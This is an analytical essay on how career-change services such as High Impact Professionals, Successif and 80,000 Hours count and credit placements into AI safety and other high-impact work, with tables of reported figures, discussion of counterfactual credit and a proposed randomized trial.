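Another of Coefficient Giving's case studies comes from global health. Simon Ling, a children's doctor, heard about HIP's program from a staff member at 80,000 Hours. After completing it, Ling had occasional calls with HIP and volunteered for the charity Clear Solutions. With support from both, Ling applied to run High Impact Medicine, which helps doctors do more good with their careers, and became its executive director in June 2025. Coefficient Giving presents this as a HIP placement, but it could equally be credited to 80,000 Hours.

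Overlapping claims can be accurate. Suppose Ling would have stayed in medicine if either the recommendation or the program had been missing. Each organization can then truthfully claim a program counterfactual of 1. If the job was worth $30,000 in credit, they would report $60,000 between them. If instead either service alone would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so each should claim zero even though together they caused the move.

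The full claim is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to keep one service going while everything else stays the same. A funder comparing a whole group of services with some other use of the money instead needs the credit divided among the services, for example with each getting $15,000 of the $30,000.

Pledges already have something like a shared record. HIP verifies them through a dashboard that Giving What We Can provides to its partners, using rules that presumably assign each pledge to one partner. Career changes have no such record. The services could start one that lists only a coded identifier for each person, the job, the start date and the names of any other services involved. They would need each person's consent, but most people whose success a service advertises would probably give it.

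### A fairer test

The best way to estimate the program counterfactual is to offer places to a random subset of qualified applicants and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Animal Advocacy Careers did this for career calls. The Polish study is closer to what HIP would need because it involved career changers with about seven years' work experience on average and checked their actual jobs.

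Dare IT had about four eligible applicants for every mentor. Each mentor chose two women instead of the usual one, and the researchers randomly decided which of the two got the place. They dropped four pairs in which the woman who got the place had found a technology job before mentoring began, leaving 152 pairs. They also randomly allocated 200 places among 400 eligible applicants to Challenges, an online program that costs about $15 a person and has participants build a portfolio of work.

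If Dare IT had counted every success, it could have reported 64 mentored women in technology jobs after four months. The results for women who lost the draw suggest that about 44 would have got such jobs anyway, so mentoring caused about 20, or 31%. Allowing for chance, the number could be anywhere from about 5 to 35. Challenges also caused about 31% of its successes. By this standard, the 0.4 in the invented example is a little high, though a higher figure would be right for a program whose participants had almost no chance on their own.

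HIP could run a similar trial. Its reviewers would sort applicants into unqualified, qualified and outstanding. HIP would give places to all the outstanding applicants and leave them out of the analysis, as the researchers did with the first 100 people who signed up for Challenges. It would then fill the remaining places by random draw from the qualified applicants. This might save work, because reviewers wouldn't have to rank people who look equally good.

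The trial would need more qualified applicants than places. Lateral Workshop had plenty of applicants to turn away, but HIP hasn't published how many people apply, and its difficulty choosing participants may mean it has too few vetted people to fill its places. Successif was admitting most applicants at one point. A service without a surplus could make half of its qualified applicants wait six months and compare the two groups before the second half starts. This is a weaker test because job changes take a long time and people on a waiting list may put off their own search until help arrives.

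Sample size is less of an obstacle for HIP than it was for the career-call trial. Two rounds as large as its recent ones might provide enough people if HIP turned away as many qualified applicants as it admitted.

The researchers took their main outcomes from LinkedIn at four and twelve months. Surveys would have been much less reliable, because about 73% of the mentored women answered the main follow-up survey, compared with about 35% of those not chosen in the draw. LinkedIn profiles were available for nearly everyone, although by twelve months the researchers had lost track of 17 Challenges participants and seven people in the Challenges control group, mostly because their profile addresses had changed.

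A trial can also show whom a program helps. Mentors tended to choose women who were likely to succeed anyway. Athey and Palikot estimated that choosing applicants by how much each would benefit could raise the average effect of the two programs from 12 percentage points to 22. Mentoring added about 14 points for women with more than five years' experience and almost nothing for those with less, while Challenges showed the reverse pattern. These estimates come from small groups of women in one country, entering an industry with far more jobs than AI safety has. Still, they give some support for offering experienced people one-to-one help, and HIP and Successif have reason to test it on their own applicants.

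Assigning places in the service at random wouldn't show whom a participant beat to a job, or how much good the job does. Employers know more about that. After a hire, the service could ask the employer whom they would have chosen otherwise, how much worse that person would have been, and how long the post would have stayed empty. The best time to ask is in the first week, while the employer still has the list of finalists and hasn't yet become attached to the new hire.

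## The placement figures published so far

The construction manager wants to know how often people like her succeed. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that judging such advice requires data on success rates and candidate quality, and that neither is available. The essay considers the problem especially serious for mid-career people, because they give up more when they change jobs.

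No service has published the share of its experienced clients who found AI risk work. The closest figure comes from High Impact Professionals (HIP), whose *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program* reports 97 career transitions among 569 participants, but those transitions cover every cause HIP considers important.

80,000 Hours publishes several placement counts, mostly without saying how experienced the people were. These include headhunting totals, the newest of which comes from De Santis, and a count of 142 people it knew had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thinks the true job board numbers could be up to three times as high as its counts.

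| Service | Period | People served | Moves claimed | What counts | Who checked | Share in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP cohort program | 2023 to September 2026 | 569 | 97 | A role HIP judges high-impact, or founding a charity or a company to give | HIP | Unknown |
| HIP cohort program, 2024 participants | To autumn 2025 | About 130 | 43 | Same | HIP | Unknown |
| HIP, all services | 2024 | 122 in the program, plus others | 36 | Same | HIP | Unknown |
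| HIP, all services | 2025 | Over 200 in the program, plus others | 50+ | Same | HIP | Unknown |
| HIP, all services | To October 2026 | Not given | 140+ | Same | HIP | Unknown |
| HIP directory | 2023 to autumn 2025 | 4,000+ profiles | 22 | A confirmed hire | HIP | Unknown |
| Successif advising | 2022 to July 2025 | 200+ | No total | No definition given | Nobody | Unknown; four job offers described, all in AI |
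| 80,000 Hours headhunting | 2023 to mid-2025 | 491 searches | 24 | A placement the search affected | 80,000 Hours | Not given, probably most |
| 80,000 Hours headhunting | 2025 to August 2026 | Not given | 40+ | An "impactful opportunity" | 80,000 Hours | Probably nearly all |
| 80,000 Hours job board | 2024 | Not given | 142 | A job, fellowship, contract or similar | 80,000 Hours | Not given |
| 80,000 Hours job board | Survey in 2025 | 91 employers | About 181 | Same | Employers, in answer to 80,000 Hours | Not given |
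| Arkose calls | December 2023 to June 2025 | 311 | No total | 78% of those who gave feedback said the call sped them up | Arkose | All, by design |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people several times. HIP's 43 movers from 2024 are also among its 97 and its 140, for example, and both headhunting rows include the first half of 2025.

No independent evaluator has checked any of these counts. HIP gets its information from participants and employers, and it can check only the giving pledges against someone else's records. Giving What We Can lists HIP among the programs it supports and repeats a total of 88 career transitions "as of 2025", but it attributes the number to HIP and says it doesn't evaluate individual charities.

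### HIP's program over nine rounds

High Impact Professionals (HIP) began its program in 2023 with a pilot round of about 20 people, and credits that round with five career transitions. Since then it has published a new running total nearly every time it recruits or raises money. HIP's *Winter 2025 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024), for example, gives the late-2024 total.

| When published | Rounds | Participants | Changed careers | "Taking steps" |
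|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, during round three | 2 | 49 | 16 (33%) | 16 |
| Late 2024 | 3 | 95 | 26 (27%) | 43 |
| Spring 2025 | 4 | 143 | 38 (27%) | 70 |
| Early 2026 | 7 | 359 | 76 (21%) | 167 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 359 | 79 (22%) | 160 |
| September 2026 | 9 | 569 | 97 (17%) | 215 |

The percentage has halved in two years, partly because most moves happen months after a round ends. Suppose every round of 100 people eventually produces 25 moves, but only five in the first two months. Two months after its second round, the program would report 30 moves among 200 people, or 15%, even though it had not got worse.

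This effect is strong in the September 2026 figure because 210 of the 569 participants were in the eighth round, which had ended about four months earlier, or the ninth, which had ended only weeks earlier. The first seven rounds would have reached 27% if they accounted for all 18 moves added since May, and 22% if they accounted for none. So 22% to 27% is a better estimate than 17% for people who have had at least about nine months to move.

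The 2024 participants show the same delay. In spring 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) knew of at most 33 moves among them (38 across four rounds, minus five from the pilot). By that autumn, it reported that 43 of the 130 participants had moved, or 33%.

But timing doesn't explain the whole drop. Because HIP has reported on the 2024 participants separately, it is possible to compare them with the 2025 participants at about the same point, roughly five months after each year's last round. (This assumes the last 2025 round ran in the autumn, as it did the year before.)

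- In spring 2025, about 33 of the 123 people who had joined in 2024 had moved, or 27%.
- In May 2026, HIP's total was 79. Without the pilot's five and the 2024 participants' 43, that leaves 31 of the 216 people who had joined in 2025, or 14%.

HIP dropped a few earlier transitions from its count during 2025, so slightly more than 31 of the 79 may belong to the newer participants. But the two groups would be level only if HIP had dropped 27 of the earlier 48, far more than the "small number" it mentions. People who joined in 2025 had therefore made transitions about half as often as earlier participants had at the same point after joining.

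The most likely explanations are that larger rounds included people less ready to move, and that High Impact Professionals (HIP) missed more of the moves that did happen. Rounds have more than tripled in size since early 2024, according to *Claudifying program operations at HIP*, while the paid staff didn't grow until the end of 2025. HIP seems to have noticed both problems, since for 2026 it planned to improve its follow-up of former participants and to "better translate participant interest into career transitions". Dropouts can't be the cause, since only 1.5% of participants dropped out in 2025. A harder job market may also have played a part.

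The "taking steps" column gives a little evidence on whether interest turns into jobs. Between early 2026 and May, the number of movers reported by High Impact Professionals (HIP) rose from 76 to 79, while the number taking steps fell by seven. If most of the 167 people taking steps were about to change jobs, more than three would probably have done so in a quarter. But three months is a short time, and HIP surveys people only every half year, so it may have learned of other moves later.

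### The yearly totals

High Impact Professionals (HIP) also publishes yearly totals for all its services. It counted 36 career changes for 2024, fewer than the 43 it later reported for that year's program participants alone, even though the 36 probably includes some directory hires. HIP made the second count months later, when more people had found jobs.

The total for 2025 is "50+", mainly through the cohort program, but it isn't clear which people this counts. In late 2024, HIP said it would count moves by people then in the fourth round toward 2024, though most of those moves hadn't happened yet. Counting 2025 the same way gives at most about 31 moves by that year's participants. Confirmed directory hires rose from 12 in late 2024 to 22 in autumn 2025, which adds roughly 10. The sum is about 41, fewer than the 50+ reported.

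Counting by the date of the move fits the "50+" figure better. The program's running total was between 26 and 38 at the start of 2025 and reached 76 soon after the year ended, so HIP learned of 38 to 50 moves in that time. Adding the directory hires gives 48 to 60. The "50+" therefore looks like a count of moves made in 2025, including directory hires. But HIP calls it an estimate, so the figure may instead allow for moves HIP expected from the latest participants.

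If HIP changed its method, someone who joined in autumn 2024 and moved the next spring could be counted in both years. There's no sign that this happened much. The pilot's five, the 36 and the 50 add up to 91, which is less than the combined 98 from the program (76) and the directory (22).

The newest total, more than 140, is harder to reconstruct. The program's 97 and the directory's 22 make 119, which leaves at least 21 moves unexplained. They may be directory hires made since autumn 2025, or people HIP referred to employers, as it now makes three to four times as many referrals in about the same staff time.

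### The $2.5 million and the 16.2× multiplier

High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimates that its work in 2025 produced $2.5 million of counterfactual impact, 16.2 times what it cost. This implies a cost of about $154,000, which is believable for an organization of its size. In late 2024, HIP had asked donors for at least $136,000 for the next year, which it expected to lead to 35 transitions, or $191,000, which it hoped would lead to 50. By its own count, it reached the higher target for about $37,000 less than the higher budget. Open Philanthropy lists a 2025 general support grant to HIP of $251,110, presumably the one that HIP says extended its funding by two years. Over two years, the grant would cover about four-fifths of spending at the 2025 rate.

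In High Impact Professionals' *Learnings from running programs for busy people*, Friedrich attributes about 10% of HIP's impact to donation pledges. That would be $250,000 of the $2.5 million, from roughly 70 pledges in 2025, 18 of which were promises to give 10% of income. Pledges alone would then cover HIP's costs about 1.6 times over, which fits its statement that they are projected to move more money than it spends in a year.

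The remaining $2.25 million comes almost entirely from career transitions, at about $45,000 each if there were 50. HIP's reported 2024 total of $1.8 million and 36 transitions also averages $45,000 each after subtracting 10% for pledges, as does an earlier partial count for 2024 of $1 million and 20 transitions. These averages are rough, because HIP gives most of the figures as minimums and the 10% share may have differed in 2024. But the dollar total seems to be close to the number of transitions multiplied by a constant, so it adds little information beyond the count.

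The $45,000 figure could be realistic. It comes to $18,000 a year over the 2.5 years that HIP's formula covers. If HIP's two counterfactual adjustments together reduced a role's value to a fifth, the average role would be worth $90,000 a year before the adjustments, about what it costs a nonprofit to employ an experienced person.

The doubts about credit that apply to the formula also strongly affect the multiplier. If HIP has claimed twice as much credit for career moves as it should, as 80,000 Hours once did for its tracked career changes, the multiplier falls from 16.2 to about 9. The multiplier also leaves out participants' unpaid time. The 216 participants in 2025 spent about 24 hours each on the program, roughly 5,200 hours in total. At $50 an hour, this time would be worth $260,000, more than HIP's budget, and including it would lower the multiplier to about 6. Leaving it out is defensible,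 because participants choose to spend the time and gain something from it, but a funder comparing the program with a less demanding one should take it into account.

*GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation*, from Giving What We Can, reports a multiplier of 7 for the same year, from $16 million in value at a cost of $2.3 million. HIP's higher multiplier doesn't make it more than twice as effective, because the $16 million is an estimate of money going to charities, whereas 90% of HIP's figure is its own estimate of what people's work is worth. The closest like-for-like comparison is between the 7 and HIP's 1.6 from pledges, but that is unfair to HIP because pledges are a sideline for it.

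### How many of HIP's moves were into AI

HIP hasn't published a breakdown of its placements by cause. The two people who can be identified from public accounts are the man who became operations director at MATS and a former AI safety worker whom HIP helped return to the field as a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy. The latter went on to co-found Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing that matters morally. Whether that counts as AI risk work depends on how broadly one defines harm from advanced AI.

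There are certainly more AI safety placements, since in 2024 High Impact Professionals (HIP) mentioned "roles in AI Safety", in the plural, among the first 16 transitions. But the two HIP participants whom Coefficient Giving profiled in 2026 went into fish welfare and medical career advice, although Coefficient Giving chose its examples mainly to illustrate global health careers. Two of the known directory hires joined Family Empowerment Media, a family-planning charity.

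Nothing published shows how many of the 97 program transitions were into AI risk work. It could be a fifth (about 19 people) or half (about 48). HIP must already know, because it estimates the value of each role, and it could publish the number without naming anyone.

### What Successif has published

Successif has published the number of its sessions and advisees but no total for career transitions. In its July 2025 account, Successif wrote that the practices it had observed "supported a majority of advisees in their transition success". This probably means that the practices helped most of those who succeeded, or that most advisees made progress of some kind. If it meant that most advisees had found AI risk work, that would be over 100 people, and Successif would surely have said so plainly.

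In its stories, Successif mentions four job offers from AI risk organizations to people who were changing occupation, and reports that other advisees joined such organizations without changing occupation. The recipients may not have accepted the offers. Successif doesn't give dates or say how many advisees are still looking for a job.

Even a complete total would need a breakdown by cause, because about half of the 200 advisees came to Successif while it helped people into every cause, before its *Join our AI program* gave priority to people heading into AI.

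The grants for Successif's advising total about $1.93 million, including $1,149,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2024, the largest grant. Dividing by 200 advisees gives about $9,600 each, but this overstates the cost of advising. The 2024 grant was for two years, so some of the money was for people advised after July 2025. Successif also spends money on studying the job market, writing courses and matching candidates with employers.

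Any cost per placement would be a guess. It would be $96,000 if 20 advisees had moved into AI risk work and $19,000 if 100 had. The lower figure might seem reasonable to a funder who expects to pay a commercial recruiter about that much for one senior hire, but the higher one would need a strong case that the people were hard to find. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2024, so it presumably saw something it liked, perhaps including figures that Successif hasn't made public.

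### Which comparisons are fair

Weak evidence about outcomes is normal in this field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs that train people for AI safety work, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and several fellowships. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

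The audit didn't cover HIP or Successif. Successif would have done badly, but HIP would have done better than most, because it publishes the number of participants alongside the number of movers, describes its method and discloses corrections. Readers can also check the totals in its announcements against each other, as above.

The audited programs report higher placement rates than HIP's 22%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The Talos Fellowship, for AI policy, reports that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) work in the field, and LASR Labs, a research program, claims 90%. These two programs choose a few people who have already decided on AI, many of whom were close to getting a job when they joined, whereas HIP takes many people who haven't settled on a cause and are still employed elsewhere. BlueDot's courses are more like HIP's program, and BlueDot says that 25% of graduates find impactful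 roles within six months. But Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot defines neither the roles nor the group it counts, so comparing its 25% with HIP's 22% is meaningless.

High placement rates can also come from selecting determined people. MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. The same concern applies to HIP, whose participants all give up evenings without a stipend.

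In a comment on the audit, a MATS representative wrote that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed studies of MATS's impact but had never published them. The representative also thought outside evaluators might lack the knowledge to judge AI safety work. One reader replied that a funder choosing among grants has a different job from an evaluator measuring what a program caused. Another wished the funder would at least publish its rough calculations for its largest grants. If Coefficient Giving has done similar studies of HIP or Successif, the results would be far more useful to applicants than the running totals.

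The fairest comparison among the published figures is between HIP's 2024 and 2025 participants, because HIP counted the same kind of move after about the same delay. HIP's directory and the 80,000 Hours headhunting service can also be compared, with 22 and 24 placements over similar periods. 80,000 Hours used a stricter test, counting only placements that it thinks a search affected, whereas HIP counts any hire it can confirm. But the directory runs mostly by itself, while most 80,000 Hours searches took hours of a headhunter's time.

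Successif's and HIP's figures can't be compared fairly, because one counts sessions and the other counts career transitions. The services also differ: Successif gives private advice and now concentrates on AI, while HIP runs a group program for people interested in any cause. Arkose's 78% is the share of people who said a phone call had sped them up, so it can't be ranked against job counts.
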